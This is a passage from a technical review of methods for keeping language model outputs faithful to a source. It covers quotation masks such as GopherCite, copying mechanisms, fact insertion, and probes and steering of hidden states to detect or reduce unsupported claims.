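A checker can only estimate whether the source supports an unfinished claim, but for a marked quotation, a program can tell exactly, at every token, whether the text so far is a continuous string in the source. If the source contains "Revenue was 2400", it also contains every shorter piece of that string, so the program never rejects a correct quotation partway through. It can reject "Revenue was 3100" without knowing how the quotation would end, because if that string isn't in the source, no longer string containing it can be. The program is therefore a perfect process verifier, and masking every token that breaks the match guarantees that the finished quotation appears word for word in the source.

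### GopherCite

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind system that used this kind of mask. It answered questions from web search results or a document the user supplied, and backed each answer with a quotation. The model wrote the claim, the document's title and the quotation as one string, with special markers around each part. The program used these markers to determine which part the model was writing and therefore which tokens to allow.

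| State | Tokens allowed |
|---|---|
| Start | Any |
| Inside the claim | Any |
| After the claim | Only the opening of a title |
| Inside the title | Only tokens that match the title of a supplied document |
| After the title | Only the opening of a quotation |
| Inside the quotation | Only tokens that begin or continue a string in the supplied documents, or that close the quotation |
| After the quotation | Any, including the opening of a new claim |

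Suppose the source is the usual sentence, "Revenue was 2400 million in 2021 and 3100 million in 2022", and the model has written that revenue in 2022 was 3100 million. It then opens a quotation and writes "Revenue was". The program allows only "2400" or the closing marker next, even if "3100" has a higher logit. Masking can make a model produce text it would otherwise rarely generate, as it did with the PyTorch function names, but here the quoted text always appears in the source.

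After a short round of fine-tuning, the model quoted perfectly about 75 per cent of the time without the mask. A mask can guarantee exact quotations only if it is implemented correctly. Menick and colleagues' mask was a prototype that lacked some features, so they also penalised inexact quotations in a later stage of training.

Paid raters judged whether each answer was a reasonable reply to the question and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. On 115 short factual questions, the best version passed both tests 80 per cent of the time, compared with 83.5 per cent for reference answers with evidence chosen by people. On 121 questions that asked for an explanation, it passed 67 per cent of the time. The system generated 64 candidate answers to each factual question and 16 to each explanatory one, and a second model trained on human ratings picked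 the best. When the system could decline the 30 per cent of questions on which its candidates scored lowest, the pass rates rose to 90 per cent for factual questions and 80 per cent for explanatory ones.

The mask contributed little to these results, which came mainly from training and selection based on human ratings. Menick and colleagues also tested the original model with the mask on and only a few examples in its prompt. On the explanatory questions, 20.7 per cent of its answers were both plausible and supported. The figure was 42.1 per cent when they instead let the model write an answer and then attached the passage with the most similar wording. The two versions also differed in how they produced and selected answers, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the mask alone.

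### Copying the right passage

A mask ensures that a quotation comes from the source, but not that it is the passage the user wanted. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to reproduce specific passages exactly: contract clauses, evidence from scientific articles, Python snippets and randomly generated security keys. One wrong character counted as a failure. Three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters succeeded in 51.9 per cent of cases on average.

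Two kinds of error were typical. Sometimes a model miscopied text within the passage, for example by writing "Ipv" instead of "IPv" in the middle of a key. At other times it kept copying past the end of the passage. Models could also stop too soon. One model, asked to copy a laboratory procedure, stopped after the first sentence.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, CopyGen, leaves the model unchanged and adds small trained components that make three decisions:

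1. When to start. The program finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the output that also occurs in the source. If the run is long enough, a classifier uses its length and the model's hidden state to decide whether to begin copying.
2. How far to go. A second component predicts a length, and the program proposes that many tokens from the source.
3. When to stop. The program runs the model over the proposed tokens and keeps them up to the first one that fails a test.

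The test depends on the source margin, which is the logit of the next source token minus the highest logit of any other token:

$$\Delta = u_{\text{source}} - \max_{w \neq \text{source}} u_w$$

Most correctly copied tokens had large positive margins, while the errors had margins clustered around zero. A model drifted when the correct token scored just below a rival, and overran when the next source token scored just above the token that should have ended the passage. CopyGen therefore adds a small learned correction to each margin, based on the margin and the model's hidden state, and continues copying while the result is positive.

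Suppose a user asks for the revenue sentence word for word, and the next sentence in the source begins with "Costs". After "2021 and", "3100" has a logit of 4.0 and "2900" has 4.3, so the margin is −0.3. A correction of +0.5 raises the margin to 0.2, and the program copies "3100". At the end of the sentence, "Costs" has a logit of 2.1 and the closing quotation mark has 2.0, so the margin is 0.1. A correction of −0.4 lowers the margin to −0.3, and copying stops.

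No constant correction could have fixed both errors, because one requires a higher margin and the other a lower one. When Zhang and colleagues added 1 to every margin, one model's average score on the contracts, articles and code rose from 58.0 to 59.5 per cent, compared with 72.9 per cent under the learned correction.

The table gives the percentage of exact matches, averaged over the three models. The mask in the second row allows only continuations consistent with the source.

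| Method | Contracts | Articles | Code | Random keys | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 13.7 | 62.3 | 76.9 | 54.5 | 51.9 |
| Mask | 0.0 | 62.5 | 89.4 | 54.5 | 51.6 |
| CopyGen | 23.6 | 86.4 | 82.7 | 88.4 | 70.3 |

CopyGen improved on ordinary decoding by about 35 per cent in relative terms and was about 15 times as fast, because it can output many copied tokens at once. The mask was no better than ordinary decoding on average, since it can't determine where the requested passage starts and ends. The mask also failed on every contract, because the clauses had to go inside a structured record whose punctuation and field names were not in the source. GopherCite avoids the second problem by applying its mask only between markers.

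Zhang and colleagues conclude that reliable copying requires explicit control during decoding, but in their results training helped at least as much. Fine-tuning the models on the same tasks, without CopyGen, raised the average to 91.3 per cent, and adding CopyGen raised it to 95.2. Fine-tuning alone took the smallest model from 5.7 to 90.1 per cent on contracts, so its earlier failures probably came more from choosing and formatting the clauses than from copying them.

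The random keys test copying more directly because their meaning gives no clue to the next character. On these keys, fine-tuning alone raised the smallest model's score only from 53.6 to 56.0 per cent, while fine-tuning with CopyGen raised it to 90.4. The two larger models reached 90 and 98 per cent with fine-tuning alone. Control during decoding therefore seems most useful for small models and for strings that they can't predict from context.

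CopyGen also needs suitable training data. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on articles and code and tested it on contracts, Qwen3-8B scored no better with it than with ordinary decoding. A program could prevent drift without any training if the model gave only the start and end positions of a passage and the program inserted the text, though the model could still choose the wrong positions.

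### Copying built into the network

Before transformers became standard, some researchers gave networks a separate mechanism for copying. The best-known design for summaries is the pointer-generator network, which See, Liu and Manning introduced in 2017. Iyer and Caragea (2026), in *BLooP*, explain that it mixes two distributions at each step:

$$p(w) = (1-g)\,p_{\text{vocab}}(w) + g \sum_{j:\,x_j = w} a_j$$

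Here $p_{\text{vocab}}$ is the ordinary prediction over the vocabulary, $x_j$ is the token at position $j$ of the source, and $a_j$ is the network's attention to that position. The network also calculates $g$, the probability of copying.

Suppose the ordinary prediction assigns probabilities of 0.5 to 2900, 0.2 to 3100 and 0.1 to 2400. Attention places a weight of 0.7 on the position of 3100 and 0.3 on that of 2400, and $g$ is 0.6. The probability of 3100 rises to 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.50. The probability of 2900, the remembered figure, falls to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so the model could still produce it. The probability of 2400, the figure for the wrong year, also rises, from 0.1 to 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.22.

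Pointer mechanisms fell out of use because attention in a transformer can already retrieve any earlier token. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, argue that finding the token is only half the task. The last layer must still convert the hidden state into a score for every token in a vocabulary that is much larger than the hidden state is long. During training, the same layer passes back only a small part of the error signal to the rest of the network. Godey and Artzi therefore add a copy head, which scores earlier positions in the text directly. Its mixture resembles the older one:

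$$p(w) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(w) + \lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}(w), \qquad \lambda = c\,(1-s)$$

The ordinary output layer calculates $c$, the probability of switching to the copy head. The copy head calculates $s$, the probability that no earlier token is suitable, in which case the ordinary prediction applies. If $c$ is 0.6 and $s$ is 0.2, copying gets a weight of $0.6 \times (1 - 0.2) = 0.48$. The model learns this from next-token prediction, without labels that mark what to copy.

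Godey and Artzi trained models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters with and without the copy head. At the largest size, the copy head raised the average score on seven standard benchmarks by 0.4 to 0.9 points. It had a much larger effect on retrieval in models with limited attention. In one test, models had to find a seven-digit number in up to 64,000 tokens of filler text. A model whose attention layers reached back only 256 tokens found the number in 14.3 per cent of cases without the copy head and 99.4 per cent with it. For a model with full attention, the rate rose only from 49.7 to 54.8 per cent.

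The main experiments measure prediction, benchmark accuracy and retrieval, not whether a source supports what the model writes. A model that copies better may still write unsupported claims, because the copy head, like ordinary attention, can draw on the model's own earlier mistakes as easily as on the source.

Much of the benefit also seems to come from better training rather than from the copying. Models with a copy head became better at predicting tokens they did not copy. When Godey and Artzi stopped the error signal from passing through the copy head to the rest of the network, most of the benefit disappeared.

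### Favouring the source's wording

Other methods add copying to an existing model without retraining it. CoCoLex, by Santosh, Elkhayat and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoLex*, is designed for legal text, where exact phrases often matter. As the model reads the source, the program stores the hidden state at each position together with the token that comes next. At each step of the answer, it looks for the stored states closest to the current one and builds a copy distribution from the tokens that followed them. It then mixes this with the model's own prediction:

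$$p(w) = \lambda\,p_{\text{model}}(w) + (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{copy}}(w), \qquad \lambda = \exp\left(-\frac{H}{\log|V|}\right)$$

$H$ is the entropy of the model's prediction, so the program copies more when the model is less certain. In practice the copy distribution gets a fairly small share. If the model divides its probability evenly among 8 tokens in a vocabulary of 32,768, then $H/\log|V|$ is 3/15 = 0.2 and $\lambda$ is 0.82, which leaves 18 per cent for copying. Even if every token were equally likely, the share would be only 63 per cent. (Santosh and colleagues also average $\lambda$ over recent steps to avoid sudden jumps.)

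With Mistral-7B, CoCoLex raised an automatic faithfulness score by 1.0 to 5.5 points on five legal datasets. Context-aware decoding lowered the score on four of them. A legal expert also rated the faithfulness of answers to 25 questions about European human rights cases on a five-point scale. CoCoLex averaged 4.44, ordinary decoding 4.24 and AdaCAD 3.84. One expert and 25 questions are not much evidence, but the three methods ranked in the same order on the automatic score. CoCoLex took 1.5 to 1.6 times as long per token as ordinary decoding.

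Its weakness is that it copies least when the model is most confident. If the model gives "2900" a probability of 95 per cent from memory, $\lambda$ will be close to 1 and the source will have almost no effect. Contrastive decoding works best on this kind of conflict.

Iyer and Caragea's own method, BLooP, is simpler still. It lists every pair of adjacent tokens within the source's sentences. Whenever the previous token and a candidate for the next token form one of these pairs, it adds a fixed amount, from 3 to 6 depending on the model, to the candidate's logit. The lookup takes almost no time.

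In the running example, this would favour the wrong figure, because a pair of words is too short to include both the year and the number. If each word is one token, the source contains the pair "was 2400" but not "was 3100", since 3100 comes after "and". Suppose the model has written "In 2022 revenue was" and gives 3100 a logit of 3.0 and 2400 a logit of 1.0. Adding 3 to the logit for 2400 raises it to 4.0, so the model now writes 2400, which is the figure for 2021.

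On real articles, the effect was mildly positive. People compared 50 pairs of summaries by Llama-3.1-8B and judged the BLooP version more faithful in 18 per cent of cases, the ordinary version in 8 per cent, and neither in 74 per cent. Iyer and Caragea call this a significant improvement, but it amounts to nine pairs against four. If each pair counts as one judgement, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 27 per cent of the time.

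They also measured how copying affects the use of new words. Human-written summaries contain some words that are not in the article. Llama used 4.0 per cent of these words with ordinary decoding and 2.0 per cent with BLooP, and its share of new word pairs fell from 3.5 to 1.5 per cent. Readability was tied in all 50 pairs of summaries. Still, halving the use of suitable new words will be a handicap when the task is to explain or combine what the source contains.

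### Inserting stored facts

Copying whole facts instead of word pairs keeps a number attached to its year. *Guidance*, a method presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, first splits facts from the documents into a prefix and a tail. For the revenue sentence, these might be "Revenue in 2022 was" and "3100 million". During generation, the program looks ahead to predict which fact the model is about to generate. If the prediction matches a stored prefix, the program replaces the model's text with the stored fact and adds a citation.

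On LongBench-Cite, a test of cited answers about long documents, this method raised the F1 score for citations by 11.2 per cent over the best earlier methods. It can still insert a wrong figure with a genuine citation if the program makes a bad match, for example if the model was about to give revenue in Europe and the program matched this to the prefix for total revenue.

*ReFactX* (Pozzi, Palmonari and colleagues) applies a strict mask to a much larger collection of facts. The researchers converted 800 million statements from Wikidata, a public database, into short texts and stored them in a prefix tree, where statements that begin in the same way share a branch. The model writes its reasoning freely until it produces the command "Fact:". The mask then allows only tokens that follow a branch of the tree until the statement is complete, after which the model writes freely again.

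When asked when the film director Danny Boyle was born, the model without the mask wrote that he was "born" on 15 September 1960. With the mask, it couldn't write "born" after his name, because no statement in the database used that word for the relation. It chose "date of birth" instead, and the only date that could follow was the correct one, 20 October 1956. Masking corrected the error because the subject and relation left only one possible answer. But the model still chose the subject and relation itself, so if it had picked the wrong person, the mask would have produced a correct fact about that person.

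The lookups added only 1.3 per cent to the time needed to generate 4,000 tokens. Pozzi and colleagues compared Llama-3.3-70B with and without the mask on 200 questions sampled from each of three public sets. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that the model answered correctly, and precision is the percentage of its answers that were correct.

| Question set | Accuracy, memory only | Accuracy, ReFactX | Precision, memory only | Precision, ReFactX |
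|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | 82.0 | 56.0 | 83.7 | 91.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 56.5 | 81.0 | 61.4 | 93.6 |
| WebQSP | 80.5 | 63.5 | 82.1 | 85.2 |

Dividing accuracy by precision gives the share of questions the model answered. On Mintaka, it answered 98 per cent from memory and 61 per cent with ReFactX. Wrong answers fell from about 16 to 5 per cent of all questions, but accuracy also fell because the model left so many questions unanswered. The prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it found no supporting facts, which is the right behaviour if supporting each answer matters more than answering more questions.

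Questions that required counting were especially hard. In a question set from Italy's central bank about company ownership and control, the two largest models answered fewer than 10 per cent of the counting questions correctly. If no statement in the database gives the number of films a director has made, a model has to write out every relevant statement, recognise when the list is complete and then count the items.

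The mask also covers only the "Fact:" lines, so the model writes its final answer freely and can still misread the facts above it. Applying either method to an ordinary document requires first turning its prose into separate facts, and the program then treats any mistake made in that step as verified.

### What a genuine quotation leaves open

A quotation can be exact and still fail to support the claim next to it. When someone asked GopherCite what day the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3", it answered "Saturday 17th March, 1977" and quoted lines that contained no date. Raters marked the answer as unsupported.

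The order of writing makes this kind of mismatch more likely. GopherCite wrote the claim first and the quotation second, so the probability of the whole output was

$$P(\text{claim}, \text{quotation}) = P(\text{claim}) \times P(\text{quotation} \mid \text{claim})$$

with every term also depending on the question and the documents. The quotation therefore had no influence on the claim. The model had to find the best evidence for a statement it had already made, even if the statement was wrong. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't ensure that the evidence reflects why the model made the claim. If the quotation came first, the model could attend to it while writing the claim, but nothing would force the two to agree.

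A quotation can also mislead because of where it stops. Suppose the model claims that revenue in 2022 was 2400 million and quotes "Revenue was 2400 million". The mask can't prevent this, because the source contains those exact words and the model is always allowed to close the quotation. A reader who saw only the claim and the quotation might well accept both. GopherCite's raters judged answers this way, and the model that selected the best candidates also received the quotation without the rest of the document. A contract may likewise state a rule in one clause and an exception three pages later, and an exact quotation of the first clause would leave out the exception.

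Even careful raters can apply a looser standard of support than this report does. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite misconceptions, raters found 59.3 per cent of GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported, but only 22.2 per cent both truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The page supports only the claim that the slogan promises wings, so a careful reader would reject the answer even without knowing whether it is true. Menick and colleagues instead treat the answer as supported but false.

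Synthesis poses a different problem, because the words of a good answer may not be in the source. A system that can write only quotations can't state the growth rate of 29.2 per cent. If it can add quotations to free text, it can state the rate and quote both revenue figures as evidence, but the mask no longer constrains the claim itself. Even then, some claims have no short quotation to support them. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which would require a list of every president's occupations. Santosh and colleagues note that CoCoLex isn't designed to combine several sources or reconcile conflicting precedents.

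The best argument for quotations is that they make answers easier for people to check, because a reader can compare a claim with one or two sentences instead of searching a whole document. Menick and colleagues point out that this helps the people who rate answers as well as those who use them. They collected about 33,000 rated pairs of answers and used them to train the model that selected candidates and decided when to decline. Exact quotation can't establish that a source supports a claim, but it contributed indirectly to the high scores by making support easier to judge for the people whose ratings trained this model.

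*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) also argues that people should be able to verify citations quickly. But it found that when the commercial systems it examined, Gemini and GPT-4 combined with Google's Vertex service, gave wrong citations, these mostly pointed to passages that resembled the claim without supporting it. People in a hurry may also mistake resemblance for support, especially when a short quotation repeats the claim's words and number. Showing the quotation within its full sentence would help and take little extra effort. In the revenue example, "in 2021" would appear immediately after "2400 million".

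## Studies of model internals: whether a model registers an unsupported claim

Matching quotations against the source involves only text, so it can't show whether the network's computation is different when a claim lacks support. When a model writes 2900 from memory instead of the source's 3100, its hidden states may differ from those of a model copying the right figure. If they do, a program might detect the error without a separate checker, or prevent it by changing the hidden states.

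This would require three things to be true:

- The signal is readable: a classifier can predict from the hidden states whether a claim is unsupported.
- The model uses the signal: it affects which token the model picks.
- Changing the signal makes the output more faithful.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. For example, a model's internal activity might predict that a claim is unsupported even if changing that activity wouldn't affect what the model writes.

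### How source and memory reach the next token

Attention units, or heads, bring information from the source into the hidden state. The feed-forward networks between them process each position separately, and earlier research suggests that their weights hold much of the model's parametric memory. In the example, an attention head might add evidence for "3100" and a feed-forward network for "2900". These roles overlap, because feed-forward networks also process what the heads have brought in.

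Some attention heads specialise in copying text from the input. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) located them by hiding a short passage, the needle, in a long irrelevant text and asking the model to reproduce it. A head counts as retrieving a token if it attends most strongly to that token in the input as the model writes it. The head's retrieval score measures how much of the needle it retrieves this way (*From Interpretability to Performance*, 2026). The same heads kept this role after further training for chat or longer inputs. The 2024 paper also found that some methods of compressing the input harm factual accuracy because they remove these heads.

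This is good evidence that models use retrieval heads to get text from the source, but it doesn't show that the heads check anything. A head performs the same operation whether it copies "2400" or "3100" into a sentence about 2022.

Huang describes DeCoRe, which uses retrieval heads for contrastive decoding. It runs the model normally and again with these heads masked, then favours tokens that become less likely in the masked run. For example, if 3100 has a probability of 40 per cent normally and 5 per cent with the heads masked, while 2900 has 60 and 95 per cent, the formula for context-aware decoding with a strength of 1 would raise 3100 to 89 per cent. DeCoRe varies the strength with the model's uncertainty. Huang warns that masking may also weaken ordinary language ability, in which case the contrast also favours tokens that depend on that ability rather than on the source.

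### Measuring reliance on source and memory

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, tried to measure the two contributions separately. They began with Llama-2-7B on RAGTruth and calculated two scores for each token.

The external context score measures, for each attention head, how closely the answer token resembles the part of the source the head attended to. The program takes the 10 per cent of source tokens that receive the most attention from the head, averages their final-layer hidden states, and computes the cosine similarity between this average and the hidden state of the answer token.

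The program calculates the parametric knowledge score for each feed-forward network. It applies the model's output layer to the hidden state just before and just after the network, which gives two sets of next-token probabilities. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them. If the network changes the probability of 3100 from 70 to 30 per cent and that of 2900 from 30 to 70 per cent, the score is 0.12.

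On average, supported answers had higher context scores than unsupported ones in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads. Unsupported answers had higher parametric scores in the later layers. Heads with larger differences in context score tended to copy more, with a correlation of about 0.4.

Neither score measures support directly. If the model writes "2400" for 2022 while attending to "2400" in the source, the context score will probably be high. The parametric score measures how much a network changes the prediction, not whether the change is right. In the example above, the parametric score would also be 0.12 if the network had raised 3100 from 30 to 70 per cent.

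A weighted combination of the scores can still detect some unsupported answers. The usual measure is AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random unsupported answer a higher score than a random supported one (0.5 is guessing). On RAGTruth, the better version of ReDeEP reached 0.75 for Llama-2-7B (against 0.73 for the best competing detector), 0.82 for Llama-2-13B (against 0.81) and 0.75 for Llama-3-8B (against 0.71). For the two Llama-2 models, the better version uses a separate embedding model to help compare whole chunks of the answer and source, so it can't flag a chunk until the chunk is complete.

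To test for a causal role, Sun and colleagues added noise to the attention of copying heads and amplified the later feed-forward networks. Both changes made supported answers less likely, more so than the same changes to other heads and networks. This shows that the model needs these parts to write supported answers, but not that they normally cause the errors.

Sun and colleagues then made the opposite change. Whenever a token's combined score passed a threshold, the program multiplied the output of the copying heads by a factor above 1 and that of the later feed-forward networks by a factor below 1. GPT-4o compared the new answers with the originals in pairs, and Sun and colleagues report that the method reduced hallucinations "to a certain extent". These comparisons are weak evidence because they don't show how many unsupported claims remained or whether the new answers contained less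 information.

In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied the two scores to Qwen3-0.6B answering questions about company financial reports. Unsupported answers again had lower context scores and, in later layers, higher parametric scores. But they did not find the same link with copying heads, so that part of the 2024 explanation may not hold beyond Llama models.

A classifier trained on the scores caught 90 per cent of the unsupported answers, though more than a third of the answers it flagged were supported. When prompted to judge the same answers, Qwen3-0.6B caught only 20 per cent. This suggests the hidden states contain information missing from the model's written verdicts, although the classifier had learned from thousands of labelled sentences and the prompted model had not.

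The classifier did about as well on GPT-4.1 mini's answers, using the hidden states of Qwen3-0.6B as that model read them. A small model can therefore supply useful signals about another model's text. But these signals come from the model reading the text, so they are not evidence that GPT-4.1 mini registered its own errors while writing.

### How much attention goes to the source

*Lookback Lens* (2024) uses attention weights alone. For each head, it compares the average attention per token on the input, $\bar A_{\text{input}}$, with the average on the answer so far, $\bar A_{\text{answer}}$:

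$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{\bar A_{\text{input}}}{\bar A_{\text{input}} + \bar A_{\text{answer}}}$$

Suppose 1,000 input tokens receive 80 per cent of a head's attention and 20 answer tokens receive the rest. The average attention per token is 0.0008 for the input and 0.01 for the answer, so the ratio of the input average to the sum of both is 0.07. With 200 answer tokens and the same split, it would be 0.44. The ratio therefore depends partly on how much the model has already written. *LEMON* (2026) explains the underlying finding that a token is more likely to be unsupported if the model attended mainly to its own earlier answer while producing it.

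A classifier trained on the ratios of all heads can guide decoding. The program samples eight candidates for the next chunk of text, scores each one with the classifier and keeps the best. Like any method that chooses among drafts, this fails if all eight contain the wrong figure. The classifier also needs 1,000 to 2,000 labelled examples.

The program only chooses among finished candidates, so the method tests whether attention can reveal errors, not whether changing attention would prevent them. Attention is also an indirect sign of error, because a model has to attend to the source even when it wrongly copies the 2021 figure into a sentence about 2022, and a correct calculation may depend mostly on intermediate results the model has already written.

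### Probes for false entities

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden state. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates, citations and similar details in long answers. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity and labelled it as supported or not. A person checked 50 of these labels and agreed with 84 per cent of them. In a separate test with planted errors, the labelling system found 81 per cent of the errors and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the unchanged entities.

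For token $i$ with hidden state $h_i$, the simplest probe calculates

$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The hidden state comes from a layer about 95 per cent of the way through the network.

The labels cover whole phrases, but an error may lie in a single token. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. The training loss therefore combines two terms:

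$$L = (1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_s \text{BCE}\left(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\right)$$

BCE is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. The first term covers every token $i$, with ten times the weight on tokens inside entities. The second uses only the highest score within each phrase $s$. If a false phrase of three tokens scores 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the first term penalises each low score by 2.3 before weighting, while the second gives the whole phrase a penalty of only 0.1. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later concentrates on the highest-scoring token in each phrase.

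On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the simple probe reached an AUC of 0.87. Training a small number of extra weights inside the model, as well as the probe, raised the AUC to 0.90. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between repeated answers, reached 0.71. The probe with the extra weights caught 72 per cent of false entities at a setting that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of supported ones. In an answer with 20 false entities and 80 supported ones, it would catch about 14 and wrongly flag 8.

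Probes trained on one model's answers also worked on other models' answers, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUC. Transfer from short to long answers was worse, with probes trained on trivia questions scoring about 0.10 lower than those trained on long text.

Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to stop generation and decline to answer when any token's score passed a threshold. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose, but reducing errors meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. The probe reads a token's hidden state after the program has picked that token, so it can be used to stop or undo an error but not to block the error's first token.

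These probes detect false entities, whether or not a source supports them. The prompts included no source, and the labels came from the web. If a document misdates an event, a probe would probably flag the document's date but not the true one. It may also miss the error in "Revenue was 2400 million in 2022", where each figure is real but the combination is wrong. Obeso and colleagues say that their method does not explicitly target contradictions of a supplied source, but they cite 2024 work by CH-Wang and colleagues that trained probes for such errors in tasks like summarisation.

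Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear probe with a small neural network and reported that AUC rose from 0.90 to 0.95 on long answers by Qwen2.5-7B. Recall at a 10 per cent false-alarm rate rose only from 69 to 70 per cent. The published AUC and accuracy figures are identical in every row for the probes, which is unlikely for two different measures.

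### Probes for support by a source

Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, trained probes on the verdicts of a checker. Llama-2-7B answered questions about supplied passages from SQuAD v2, a collection in which some questions have no answer in the passage. Mistral-7B then judged whether the passage supported each answer. The probes learned to reproduce these verdicts from Llama's hidden states, so they needed no checker afterwards. (Probes can also serve as rewards in training, which changes the model itself.)

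On 5,000 held-out answers, a probe that averaged all the hidden states reached an AUC of 0.74. The best probe, a small transformer that processed each layer and then combined them, reached 0.86. It added less than 4 milliseconds to an average generation time of 4.3 seconds.

This is more direct evidence about source support than the entity probes provide, but it has two weaknesses. A probe could score well partly by recognising unanswerable questions, without comparing any claim with the passage. The probes also read up to 96 steps of the finished answer. Salehmohamed and colleagues point out that each hidden state exists before the model emits the next token, but they did not measure how early the probes detect an error or use the probes to change an answer.

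### Changing the forward pass

A program can also edit hidden states while the network runs. In activation steering, it adds a fixed vector $v$ at a chosen layer, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The vector is often the difference between the average hidden states in two sets of examples. A projection instead keeps or removes the part of the hidden state that lies along certain directions. For a state of (3, 4) and a direction of (1, 0), adding twice the direction gives (5, 4), while projecting the direction out gives (0, 4). Unlike addition, which changes every state by the same amount, a projection has an effect that depends on the state. Researchers can also scale the output of attention heads or disable the heads.

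The position of the edit matters as much as its form. Huang distinguishes three cases:

- Editing the last position of the prompt affects the prediction of the first answer token. It influences later tokens only through that choice and through the keys and values stored at that position in later layers.
- Editing each new token repeats the change throughout the answer.
- Editing all prompt positions changes the stored encoding of the source, which every later token can read.

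If the source and the model's memory conflict in the third sentence of a summary, an edit to the last prompt position may have little effect by then. An edit to every new token still has an effect there, but it also changes words that needed no correction. Editing the stored source is even riskier, because it has to be done before it is clear which facts the answer will use.

The choice of examples also affects how well steering works. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) kept the edit the same and changed only which hidden states the vector came from, and success rates changed substantially. The best vectors came from moments when the model was about to produce or continue the desired behaviour, not from text that merely contained it. These experiments covered general steering tasks rather than the use of sources.

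### Steering towards the source

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, looked for a single direction that controls whether a model follows the source or its memory. They collected questions that a model answers correctly alone but gets wrong after reading a false passage, such as "The capital of France is Lyon." The direction is the average hidden state for the question alone minus the average for the passage and question. Adding it to the hidden state at one layer, only at the last prompt position, makes the model favour memory, and subtracting it there makes the model favour the source.

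The table gives percentage scores before and after steering towards the source. The passages in NQ-Swap and RGB contain deliberately false answers. CRAG uses retrieved passages that may be long, outdated or only partly relevant.

| Model | NQ-Swap | RGB | CRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.4 → 55.5 | 62.0 → 82.0 | 23.7 → 25.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.7 → 56.0 | 72.0 → 79.0 | 27.5 → 30.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.6 → 65.4 | 71.0 → 88.0 | 26.6 → 27.7 |
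| Mistral-7B | 45.8 → 60.2 | 81.0 → 86.0 | 27.3 → 28.5 |

So the edit makes models follow a contradicting source more often. ContextFocus, an earlier steering method, raised Llama's RGB score only to 69. But a higher RGB score means the model follows false evidence more often, so RGB measures faithfulness, not factuality. On CRAG, the closest of the three to ordinary retrieval, the gain was at most 2.5 points.

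The same edit introduced errors when no passage contradicted the model, reducing accuracy to between 86 and 92 per cent on four sets of questions that Llama had answered perfectly. Context-aware decoding has a similar weakness.

It is less clear what the direction represents. As a control, Lou and colleagues calculated another direction from irrelevant passages, which contain no rival answer. On the ParaConflict set, the original direction raised the share of answers from memory from 15.9 to 86.5 per cent, and the control raised it to 74.0. The control therefore produced about four-fifths of the effect, although it was calculated without any conflict between source and memory. Steering towards the source on the same set depended more on the original direction, which raised the share of answers from the source from 81.7 to 96.5 per cent, while the control raised it only to 83.2.

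*TASK Memory* (2026) argues against steering a model towards its context on every request. An assistant may store notes about a user that matter for one question and not for the next, and constant steering makes it follow the irrelevant ones too. The paper instead proposes choosing, for each note and question, between a vector that encourages use of the note and one that restrains it. Steering also can't replace the source. The paper cites a finding by Jumle that models made clean use of at most 15 per cent of facts stored only as steering vectors, compared with 96 to 98 per cent when the facts were in the input.

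### A readable signal that the model may not use

Steering can force a change by pushing hidden states beyond their normal range. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, therefore tested whether models use a direction without steering. They gave models false claims stated with different degrees of authority, such as "The grass is definitely purple" and "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple". They computed the direction as the average difference in hidden states between high- and low-authority prompts whose claims were true.

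Adding four times this difference to low-authority prompts raised the share of answers that followed the false claim from 14 to 76 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. The stricter test only exchanged values that occurred naturally. Let $z$ be the position of a hidden state along the authority direction $s$. The program gave a low-authority prompt the value from its high-authority twin, and left the rest of the state alone:

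$$h'_{\text{low}} = h_{\text{low}} + (z_{\text{high}} - z_{\text{low}})\,s$$

Shih and colleagues also made the reverse swap, and repeated both swaps at eight layers. They report that the swaps closed 68 per cent of the gap between high and low authority in Qwen, 56 per cent in Llama and 30 per cent in OLMo, while swaps along random directions closed almost none. Their measure adds the effects of the two swaps, so a direction that carried the whole effect would score 200 per cent. On average, one swap reproduced about 34, 28 and 15 per cent of the effect. These results are still good evidence that the models use part of this signal, at least in short questions about colours.

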